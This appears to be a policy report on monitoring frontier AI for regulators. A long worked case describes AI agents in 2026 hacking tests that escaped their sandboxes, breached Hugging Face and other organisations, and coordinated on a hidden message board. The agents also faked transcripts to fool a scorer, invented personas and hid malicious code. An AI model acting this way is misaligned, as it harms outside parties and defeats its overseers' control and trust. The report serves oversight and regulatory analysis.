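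Regulators can avoid most of this by asking for two kinds of report. A developer could quickly and individually report any event in which an agent reached outside systems or defeated human oversight, whether or not anyone was hurt. It could list minor events in a quarterly table, along with the number of runs in which it looked for them. An entry such as 67 attempts in 475 runs would give the regulator a rate, which a count of news stories does not.

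The risk of self-incrimination is harder to deal with. A candid report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer notes that this would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety researcher. In New York, the office that receives the reports must consider passing them to the Attorney General, who can sue developers for breaking the law. In a doubtful case, a lawyer might well advise a developer to file a short report or none.

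The EU's assurance that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing helps only a little, since the AI Office can still act on the facts in it. LawAI suggests a safe harbour, like the one in aviation, that would protect a company from sanctions for what it reports. Protecting reports of every incident would be too generous, because a careless developer could escape punishment for serious harm by reporting it promptly. The case for protection is much stronger for near misses, where there is no victim to compensate and the regulator would probably never hear of them otherwise. Protection should depend on the developer reporting promptly and keeping the evidence, and it should not cover a developer that fails to fix the fault it reported.

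## A worked case: the AI agent incidents of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 the model repository Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into its systems. The public learned whose agent it was five days later. Within three weeks of the announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all disclosed that agents in hacking tests had acted against real organisations. An analyst logging the news as it came out would have had to revise nearly every early entry by the end of August.

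### OpenAI's first account

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its own models had carried out the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, and the company described the other as "an even more capable pre-release model". OpenAI had been running them on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular software flaw to retrieve a flag. It had switched off the filters that customers face so that it could measure the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes, sealed computing environments whose only outside link was an internal server that supplied software packages. They found a previously unknown flaw in that server, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to steal the answers to the test.

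Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) took the attack as evidence that models were getting better at complex hacking, particularly with safeguards removed. That conclusion has held up, but OpenAI updated other details on 28 July. It said that the unnamed model was an internal prototype it had never meant to release, and that agents had also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services. The update was seven bullet points long, while Hugging Face's report ran to 23 pages, according to Fortune (2026). At that stage outsiders knew far more about the damage at Hugging Face than about what had gone wrong inside OpenAI.

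### Anthropic's three breaches

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. Staff began on 23 July, and by the next day they had found six runs in which Claude had broken into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusions.

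All six runs involved test environments supplied by Irregular. The prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the machines were online. The three models involved behaved differently:

- Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs, attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and reached several hundred rows of live data. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the system as real in every run, and it carried on.
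- Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software library. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

In its July post, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure", meaning that the test set-up was more to blame than the models' behaviour. In a later assessment, it was more critical of Mythos 5. The model had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet, and its actions were consistent with knowing that the internet was real. When researchers edited the transcript to make the situation clearer, the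 model still attacked. An analyst who recorded only the July explanation would have an incomplete explanation of the incident that worried Anthropic most.

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate is a poor guide to how often Claude would attack a real system, because Anthropic did not report how many of the runs had an open connection. Incident counts are also a poor guide. The OECD's public incident monitor combines all three breaches in one entry, *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), whose AI-written summary attributes them to misconfigured test environments.

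### AISI's own incident

AISI began its test on 25 July, four days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic had already stopped its own hacking tests but did not publish its findings until 30 July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that the institute was comparing two simulated networks, using seven models with the developers' hacking filters switched off. It deliberately gave the agents internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would.

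On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through an anonymity network. Staff found that an agent running Mythos 5 had proposed malicious code to a real open-source project, and they ended every run within an hour of the alert. The agent had invented people to vouch for its code and sent messages to real people. When somebody challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

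Willison (2026), a blogger on AI and software, found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters had attacked real targets. AISI took the behaviour more seriously. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the institute considered it the clearest case it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so. The set-up created the opportunity, and AISI found that faulty prompts had made the task look unsolvable in some runs. But in others the agent overstepped even though it had everything it needed to solve the task properly, so the set-up only partly explains the behaviour. AISI could not say how far the agent understood that its targets were real.

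AISI told OpenAI on 3 August that GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken unsanctioned actions. The next day OpenAI (2026) published an account that also described a separate breach. During a test by Irregular, an OpenAI model had broken into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target, much as Opus 4.7 had. Irregular had linked this to other laboratories' incidents in the same testing environment. An analyst should cross-reference the OpenAI and Anthropic entries because one contractor's mistake contributed to both.

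### Who knew what, and when

The table combines the three events. Several of its early entries became public only on 26 August.

| Date (2026) | Who knew | What they knew | Later correction or addition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late May | A team inside OpenAI | An agent had used an unauthorised message board, and agents had reached the internet against the rules | OpenAI said the leaders of its July response did not know about the board |
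| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were probing the internal network | Staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of the package server | OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July; agents broke out again the next day |
| 13 July | Hugging Face | An intruder was in its systems, and it cut off access | OpenAI identified the agents as its own on 20 July |
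| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face to get test answers | METR found that learning how the test was scored was probably the stronger motive |
| 24 July | Anthropic | Claude had entered three organisations' systems | Public on 30 July; a later assessment was more critical of Mythos 5 |
| 28 July | The public | No model planned for release had helped to exploit Hugging Face | A relative of the forthcoming Astra model had broken into OpenAI's own systems on 19 July |
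| 28 July | AISI | Its agents had acted against real people | Public by 4 August |
| 5 August | The public | OpenAI's agents had coordinated the attack on a secret message board | The full chronology followed on 26 August |

Analysts should record the exact wording of a denial. OpenAI's statement of 28 July about models planned for release, for example, covered only the attack on Hugging Face. The later account does not contradict it, but a reader of the statement could have concluded that nothing related to the next commercial model had misbehaved.

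### What OpenAI had missed

OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, traces the problem back to May, whereas the July account began with the agents' escape. On 12 May an agent in a training run needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package server asking other agents for it. Other agents found the notes and began leaving their own. By late May, agents were also using the server to reach the internet.

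OpenAI had three chances to understand this before the attack. The first was the observation in late May. The second came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the package server as a message board, and advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The third came on 5 July, after the agents' heavy use had crashed the server, when responders discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. They removed the access and closed the known routes, but the leaders of the response didn't realise how important the message board was.

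The agents rebuilt the board on 8 July. Over the next five days they found exposed Hugging Face credentials, ran code on 41 of the company's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. Agents later took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

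OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face (Fortune, 2026). On 17 July, it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach affected its own data. OpenAI began investigating after an alert on 19 July about activity inside its own network. The next day, staff linked this activity to the attack when they found credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced in response. OpenAI's July post said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", which gives the team more credit than these events justify.

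OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) partly explains why the agents went so far. It reports that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) before the incident, and that those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as any other (93/198 divided by 7/700). Many agents already had the flag, because they had worked out how the benchmark generated it, but they had read that the scorer would also check whether they had used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack on Hugging Face could not have improved their scores.

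### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI also let in outside investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They spent six days on its premises over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The internal prototype powered about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 5%.

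The agents worked together to a degree that would be hard to predict from tests of single agents. One coordinator assigned hundreds of jobs to other agents. Some agents agreed to risk failing their own tasks so the rest could learn how the scorer worked. Many recognised in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but joined in because it might help the group. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part.

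Agents also faked some of the records that investigators would later rely on. In at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while actually running another. These were small, obvious trials meant to fool the automated scorer. The Redwood investigator's summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), adds that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. Analysts should still consider that an agent may have altered its own transcript.

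Critics objected that OpenAI had set the scope. It chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence came from the final week. The investigators agreed to answer seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. They did not examine the message boards in May, the takeover of OpenAI's cluster, the failure of its safeguards or the quality of its own investigation. The inquiry therefore cannot settle whether OpenAI should have stopped its tests in June, which is probably what a regulator would most want to know. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but METR reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important beyond the redactions acknowledged in the text.

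METR disclosed other limits. The investigators could not run the internal prototype themselves. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack. These assistants made mistakes, and one did not make clear that an agent's proposed change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 in free credits. It also acknowledged that its wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in had influenced some of its editorial decisions.

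Despite these limits, the counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The investigators traced 100 random messages back to their senders and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The account of the agents' motives is less certain because it depends more on GPT-5.6 Sol's reading. More access clearly helped. The investigators worked from about 285 selected transcripts during the first two visits, and substantially revised their report after OpenAI gave them 1,196 from a broader search, some of which they already had.

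### How often did AISI's agents overstep?

AISI published more of the numbers needed to calculate a rate. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Each run used one model, so Mythos 5's 17 actions must have occurred in the other nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share of runs | Actions |
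| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The share of runs is more informative than the number of actions, because most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent. A headline saying that Mythos 5 committed 17 of 19 violations is accurate but makes the behaviour sound more widespread than it was.

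The 43 Mythos 5 runs were not independent, so the standard formula for a margin of error, which would put the true rate between about 11% and 35%, does not apply. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* (2026) and AISI's report describe runs that took place side by side on the open internet, where agents could affect one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's single run was also linked to the others, because it reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left in public. Without that token, the run might have contained one unsanctioned action, or none.

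Linked runs contain less information than the same number of independent ones. Statisticians often allow for this by dividing the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs in each linked group and ρ measures how alike their outcomes are. If the Mythos 5 runs fell into groups of about ten, with ρ at 0.3, the divisor would be 3.7, so the 43 runs would count as about 12 independent ones and the range would widen to between 7% and 50%. AISI's post doesn't give the figures needed to choose m and ρ, and the correction treats links as mutual, whereas here earlier agents influenced later ones. The accurate entry is therefore "9 of 43 runs, some of them linked", without a margin of error. To get a rate less affected by the links, an analyst could ask AISI which runs began before any agent left material in public, and which later runs never came across it.

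All 122 runs also came from a single evaluation, which had open internet access and some faulty prompts, so the 21% figure is not an estimate of how often Mythos 5 would attack strangers when customers use it.

### Did anyone have to report these events?

California's law was in force throughout, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach. The breach caused no death, injury or catastrophic damage, so only the clause about a model deceiving its developer could have applied. The agents got around controls by exploiting software flaws, and they faked records to fool an automated scorer. A prosecutor could argue that this amounts to deceiving the developer, but the argument would be weak.

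Even if the law had covered the breach, it is unclear when the 15-day deadline would have fallen. Counted from the alert of 27 June, it would have fallen on 12 July, in the middle of the attack. Counted from 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face breach, it would have fallen on 4 August. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so the law would have required an earlier warning only if the 15 days had started in June or early July.

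Lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act applied at all. Huxiu reads the research exclusion as covering OpenAI's internal prototype, which was still in testing. It is harder for OpenAI to claim the exclusion for GPT-5.6 Sol, because customers could already use that model. Few of the agents ran on it, but one of those ran code on a Hugging Face server and others copied private data. OpenAI could reply that it was testing a configuration nobody could buy, but this seems weak because switching off outside filters does not turn a model on the market into a research prototype.

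The other dispute is over what counts as a serious incident. The breach injured nobody and damaged no physical property, so the case for reporting it rests mainly on the Commission's guidelines, which add cybersecurity breaches to the definition. A broad reading of that addition covers a model breaking into another company. A narrower reading covers only attacks on the model and the provider's own infrastructure, which might include the takeover of OpenAI's cluster but not the damage at Hugging Face. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rule better.

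Anthropic's case involving Opus 4.7 might be a better test of EU law, because a commercial model took real data from an outside company. Anthropic dated the earliest incidents to April but did not say whether those runs came before or after the model's release, which could affect whether the research exclusion applies. California's law would not have covered any of Anthropic's three breaches, because nobody was hurt and the losses were far below a billion dollars.

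AISI neither provided nor developed the models it tested, so neither law required it to report anything. The attempted attacks in its case also failed, and both laws mostly leave out such near misses. The federal definition of a control incident would fit the Hugging Face attack and probably AISI's case, but the agencies published it only in October. The definition fits Anthropic's breaches less easily, because the prompts had set no limits on where Claude could search.

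Regulators and the public therefore learned of all three events mainly because the organisations chose to disclose them. The organisations did so quickly once they understood what had happened, but a company with more to lose might not have.

### The tests as a source of risk

The risk in each case came from an attempt to measure risk. All three organisations had deliberately tested models with safeguards removed.

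| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internet access | Blocked, but agents found a flaw | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Obstacle in the task | Many tasks had no known solution | Claude had trouble reaching its simulated target in two of the three incidents | Faulty prompts made some tasks look unsolvable |
| How staff found out | An alert about other activity, six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended | A search of old transcripts | General security monitoring, after three days |

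In every case, the agents faced tasks that were, or seemed, impossible to solve as intended. Testers can't always avoid this, because nobody knows in advance whether every software flaw is exploitable. But they can check that a task works, let the agent give up, and stop runs that go a long time without progress.

Anthropic thinks that a clearer prompt about which systems were in scope would probably have kept Claude off the internet. That may be true of its own cases, in which the prompt was wrong about the internet connection. But the agents in the Hugging Face attack had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw, and they put great effort into getting around those instructions, which is a good reason not to rely on prompts. Network limits and monitoring during the run do not depend on the agent's cooperation.

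AISI already had detailed network controls in its other evaluations and is now building them into its simulated networks, where staff will have to justify internet access each time. It is also adding monitoring that will be able to block an agent's actions as they happen, checking that tasks are solvable, and searching past evaluations for similar behaviour. OpenAI announced more isolated sandboxes and much more monitoring of models' written reasoning, while Anthropic promised continuous transcript monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. These are plans by the organisations that had the failures, so a regulator should ask for evidence that the new controls stop an agent in practice.

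The monitoring service also has to change its register, because none of the release-based sources would have listed OpenAI's prototype, the OpenAI model related to Astra or Anthropic's research model. Even after the disclosures, an analyst could easily have counted the prototype twice, because OpenAI calls it "Internal Model 1" and METR calls it "HPIM". OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the prototype's family by 23 July, then found another version still running and stopped it on 29 July. The row for each version should therefore give the date someone confirmed it was off. The register also needs entries for hacking tests with reduced safeguards, listing who runs them, what the agents can access and who monitors the tests.

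AISI has since found a way to test for this behaviour. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people install, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. If testers reset the simulation before each run, agents cannot use accounts or messages left over from earlier runs, so an analyst can calculate a margin of error for the attack rate.

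## Writing the briefing

An official deciding what to do about a model will rarely read the register, the test transcripts or the incident records, so the briefing has to include the few findings that bear on the decision and state how far to trust each one. The British government's Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA, 2025) publishes standards for analysts whose readers are in much the same position, and most of these standards suit AI monitoring well.

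### The form of an entry

Each entry should cover what changed, the evidence and its grade, how sure the analyst is, which earlier statement the entry revises, which decision it bears on, and what to watch next.

The account of what changed should include a judgement that events could prove wrong. PHIA asks for a hypothesis, a probability in words and a timeframe. A statement like "Open-weight models are a growing concern" is too vague to be proved wrong, so nobody can learn anything by checking it a year later.

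Three grades of evidence are probably enough. Grade A could be an independent tester's measurement with the conditions reported, grade B an independent measurement with thin data or missing details, and grade C a claim from someone with an interest in the answer. A grade C claim may still be true, and for an unreleased model it may be the only evidence available. PHIA also expects analysts to include contradictory evidence that matters and to point out when a judgement rests on an assumption.

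The earlier statement is the easiest part to forget. An official who read in December that hacking ability doubled every eight months and in May that it doubled every 4.7 months needs to know that the second figure replaces the first.

If the analyst can't name a decision that the finding could affect, the finding can usually stay in the register. British analysts are supposed to settle which decisions matter with the reader beforehand, because *The Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* expects them to work with their customer to refine what the customer needs. The EU's contractors could use the thresholds from the workshops with the AI Office for the same purpose.

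### Likelihood and confidence

An analyst who writes that an attack "might" happen has told the official almost nothing. PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives a yardstick that ties seven phrases to ranges of probability:

| Phrase | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Remote chance | Above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | About 25% to 35% |
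| Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | About 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

The yardstick's ranges leave gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is exactly even has to choose a term for a higher or lower chance. PHIA prefers words to figures because most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as "55%" would make them look more precise than they are. Much of the evidence on AI is quantitative, so a monitoring service should report measured results as numbers, such as 9 of 43 runs, and use the yardstick for judgements about what will happen or what a result means.

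Likelihood is the chance that a statement is true, and confidence is how sound and stable the basis for that estimate is. PHIA rates confidence as high, moderate or low. The rating depends on the information available, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex and fast-moving the subject is. Because AI is complex and changes quickly, high confidence will be rare in forecasts about it.

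Suppose an analyst judges two statements "likely". The first, that an open-weight model can complete a certain network intrusion, rests on tests by three laboratories. The second, that a developer runs an unreleased model overnight without approval, rests on one whistleblower's account. The probability is the same, but one reply from the developer could move the second statement to "almost certain" or "remote chance", whereas another test would probably leave the first at "likely".

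Readers can easily misread "low confidence" as "unlikely". When something is likely but confidence is low, the official should usually take reversible steps that require little effort and seek the missing information. PHIA asks analysts to explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, what would reduce it.

### A worked entry on open-weight models

The gap between open-weight and closed models is a good example because the published figures seem to conflict. In July 2026 AISI put the gap in hacking ability at four to seven months. CAISI finished an assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. It found the model was level with a closed model from four months earlier in hacking ability, and with one from six months earlier in overall ability.

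In October, Barry compared closed models with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In December, Raschka (2026) calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, was only 93 days behind on general ability. An official who received these figures one at a time might think the gap had widened in the autumn and then halved.

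The figures differ partly because Raschka did not measure hacking. Most of the remaining difference comes from when each count stops. AISI counts the months between the two models' releases, while Barry's figure seems to run up to October. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If the count stops at the end of August instead, Barry's comparison gives about four to six months, which agrees with AISI.

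Raschka gives the gap both at release and at a later date. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The second figure grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open-weight model. The 64-day gap between releases is the right one for estimating how long defenders have after a closed model comes out.

In December, AISI updated its estimate of the gap between open-weight and closed models. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (AISI, 2026) found that the new model did about as well as a closed model from June on three new simulated networks, and concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before releasing the weights, but AISI's result suggests that this did not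 leave the model far behind the frontier.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits on its own, about five months after Mythos Preview, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. The researchers work at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so this source also needs careful grading.

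The finished entry might look like this. The forecast and its probability are illustrative.

| Part | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| What changed | Open-weight models now match the hacking ability of leading closed models four to seven months after those models' release. In most of 2025 it took six to ten months. An open-weight model will likely equal GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on AISI's or CAISI's hacking tests by 30 April 2027. |
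| Evidence and grade | A: tests by AISI and CAISI. B: Barry, because some scores in the index come from only a few tests. C: Fasano and colleagues, on a competitor's model. |
| How sure | Likely (55% to 75%), with moderate confidence. Two government testers agree, but they have compared only a few models, and one unusual release could change the estimate. Testing every leading open-weight model within a month of release would raise confidence. |
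| Earlier statements revised | Withdraws the planning figure of six to ten months. Replaces July's "the gap is narrowing" with "the gap narrowed by mid-2026 and has roughly held since". |
| Decision it bears on | How soon operators of essential services must be ready for a new level of attack, and which defenders should get early access to closed models. |
| What to watch | Release dates for weights; whether developers delay weights or remove hacking data, and whether tests show any effect; the next comparison by AISI. |

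The forecast is only "likely", even though AISI's comparisons in 2026 all fell within seven months. GPT-6 Astra may be unusually hard to match, and an institute would also have to test the open-weight model and publish the results by the deadline.

A quarterly briefing may not mention a new closed model until three months after its release. If comparable open weights follow five months after that release, defenders would have two months to prepare, or one if the gap is four months. The organisations with early access to Mythos Preview used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software, as Fasano and colleagues report. ENISA waited so long for access to Mythos that the weights of GLM-5.3 were already public, or about to be, by the time it could start testing. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index, against 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart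 (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, but that difference would have done little to protect a power company.

Once a capable open-weight model is public, defenders also have less time to deal with each new flaw. Open-source projects often publish the code that fixes a flaw before they send the update to users. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes in the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Telling users to install updates sooner would not help, because the updates did not exist yet. Advice should go to software makers, who can shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it.

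### How often to report

If ability doubles every d months, a figure that is t months old is too low by a factor of 2^(t/d). With a doubling time of 4.7 months, that factor is about 1.6 after a quarter (2^(3/4.7)) and about 5.9 after a year (2^(12/4.7)). The table also uses doubling times of eight months, which is AISI's older estimate, and 2.9 months, which is a rough figure for tests with large token budgets.

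| Doubling time | After one month | After three months | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 months | 1.1 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.2 | 1.6 | 5.9 |
| 2.9 months | 1.3 | 2.0 | 17.6 |

Figures are often old before anyone reads them. AISI estimated a 4.7-month doubling time in February 2026 and published it in May. If a quarterly briefing includes a three-month-old result and officials rely on it until the next issue, the result will be six months old by then and, at that rate of growth, too low by a factor of 2.4.

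A regulator needs urgent notices, regular briefings and annual reviews, each with its own content. For regular briefings, a quarter is about the shortest interval over which a trend is worth restating. Time horizon estimates can be wrong by a factor of two simply because of the choice of tasks. A monthly change of 16% would be too small to distinguish from that error, and analysts writing monthly briefings would spend their time explaining noise. Urgent notices cover events that can't wait a quarter, such as a release of weights, a newly broken safeguard or an agent escaping from a test. Annual reviews suit questions that need a longer view, including whether the tests still measure the right things.

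The joint note on Kimi K3 is a good example of an urgent notice. UK AISI and CAISI published it on 23 July 2026, a week after Moonshot released the hosted model and four days before the weights were due. They labelled the assessment preliminary and reported that the model was significantly below the most recent frontier models. An urgent notice can be useful even when the news is fairly reassuring, because officials otherwise have to rely on headlines.

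The best-known annual review is the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Independent experts write it, and a panel with members from 30 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD gives technical feedback. The report makes no policy recommendations. Britain paid the Canadian institute Mila £720,000 to deliver the second edition over about ten months, according to DSIT's *International Resource* (2025). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) has a narrower scope than the first edition because, after consultation, its editors limited it to emerging risks at the frontier.

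In *International AI Safety Report 2025*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) wrote that significant changes could happen within months, "sometimes weeks". The report's leaders decided during 2025 that a yearly report was too slow, and introduced shorter Key Updates. The first, in October 2025, covered only areas where a lot had changed since January, mainly capabilities and what they meant for a few risks. The second, in November, covered safeguards and risk management (Australian Government, *Second key update*, 2025).

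Splitting the updates by subject kept them short, but it may leave a subject without an update for months. The October update put the best 50% time horizon at over two hours. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, for a model released the following February. Key Updates explain changes well, but a regulator making a decision still needs current figures.

For its first two years, AISI shared results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. Private reports can name models and describe weaknesses that attackers could use, but outsiders can't check them, and people who run hospitals or power stations don't receive them. The public report of December 2025 reached those people, but it combined results and didn't name models. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered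 by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, described the report as neither a prediction nor an assessment of real-world risk, so a regulator would have to add its own judgement about risk.

### How briefings fail

New releases are easy to write about because the developer supplies the announcement and the scores. An old open-weight model that nobody has retested generates no news, so the briefing can overlook it. Signs of this problem are entries in date order and a growing share of entries that name no decision. To prevent it, the analyst can order entries by the decision they affect and include in every issue a standing list of the risks agreed with the regulator, even if the entry for a risk is just "no change".

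Old figures also stay in use long after better ones exist. In May 2026 the government's press release on AISI's report still gave the eight-month doubling time, although AISI had published the shorter estimate. Every figure in a briefing should have an expiry date. If an error of 50% would matter to the decision, a time horizon with a doubling time of 4.7 months expires after 4.7 × log₂ 1.5, or just under three months. When a new figure arrives, the writer should mark the specific figure it replaces as withdrawn but leave it readable. For example, *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), by the consultancy Booz Allen, keeps its original findings unchanged and has an addendum that states which rankings are replaced.

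Contractors often depend on the developers they assess for early access, free computing credits or paid work. The effect on the briefing is hard to see in any single entry, but over a year the contractor may describe generous companies more gently, or the regulator may learn of unflattering findings only from the press. Each entry should therefore list what the contractor received from the developer, and someone without such ties should check the draft against the evidence. The regulator can also use its legal powers to obtain access, so that the contractor doesn't have to ask for it as a favour.

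A contractor also depends on the regulator to renew its contract. PHIA tells analysts to resist pressure, deliberate or not, to shape an assessment. The contract could support this by giving the contractor a right to record disagreement in the briefing and requiring the regulator to keep the first draft.

A correct briefing can still fail if secrecy keeps it from the people who could act on it. For example, an entry might describe a flaw in hospital software but be restricted so that no hospital can read it. For each restricted entry, analysts can check whether the people who have to act are allowed to receive it. They should write the shareable version first, with the action and the deadline, and put the technical detail in a restricted annex, since a hospital can disconnect a vulnerable system without knowing how the exploit works.

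The service also needs a log of every forecast, with its date, probability and outcome, because none of these remedies shows whether the analysts' judgements are any good. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) describes a similar practice in an investor's annual report, which makes predictions each year and later grades them. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered an earlier judgement after a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures in October. A regulator shouldn't have to rely on analysts' willingness to revisit their judgements, so analysts should log a date for checking each forecast when they make it.

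A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Suppose an analyst called one event highly likely, one likely, one unlikely and one a remote chance, and all but the last happened. If p is the middle of each range, the four scores are about 0.02, 0.12, 0.49 and 0.00, an average of 0.16. Most of that comes from the event the analyst called unlikely, so that is the judgement to re-examine.

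The log can also show whether the analyst uses words such as "likely" correctly. Of 20 events called likely, 11 to 15 should happen. If 19 do, the analyst has been too cautious, and officials may have delayed action as a result. A result of 10 or 16 could easily be luck, so a service that makes 20 forecasts a year should collect several years of results before judging an analyst on small differences. The service can correct a badly missed forecast in the next briefing.

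## From briefing to regulatory decision

A briefing may convince an official that a model is dangerous, but the evidence has to meet a legal test before the regulator can restrict the model or fine its developer. In the EU, the process can start with a qualified alert, a reasoned warning to the AI Office from a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. The Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). California and Britain gather much of the same evidence but have weaker powers to act on it.

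### How an alert becomes a measure

The European Commission's *Article 90* lets the panel issue an alert if it has reason to suspect that a model either poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The second ground could cover a model that its developer never had to notify, such as Birch, the imaginary open-weight model trained with less compute than the threshold. The alert must name a contact at the company, describe the facts and explain the panel's reasons. Because suspicion is enough, the panel could rely on a well-graded briefing without testing the model itself.

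The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members, 31 out of 60, to vote for an alert. Members can start work on an alert themselves, but the Commission pays them only for tasks that the AI Office has requested. If they need confidential information from a developer, a third of the panel has to support the request, and the office can refuse it. Only the member leading the task and two colleagues may read the information, so at least 28 of the 31 votes would come from people who hadn't seen it.

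The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to use its powers or close the alert. If it asks the panel for more information, the two weeks start only when the information arrives. The panel doesn't seem to have issued an alert yet. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (2026) describes the panel's work up to 23 November and mentions none. The office can act without an alert, and apparently did so when it sent its first information requests in August.

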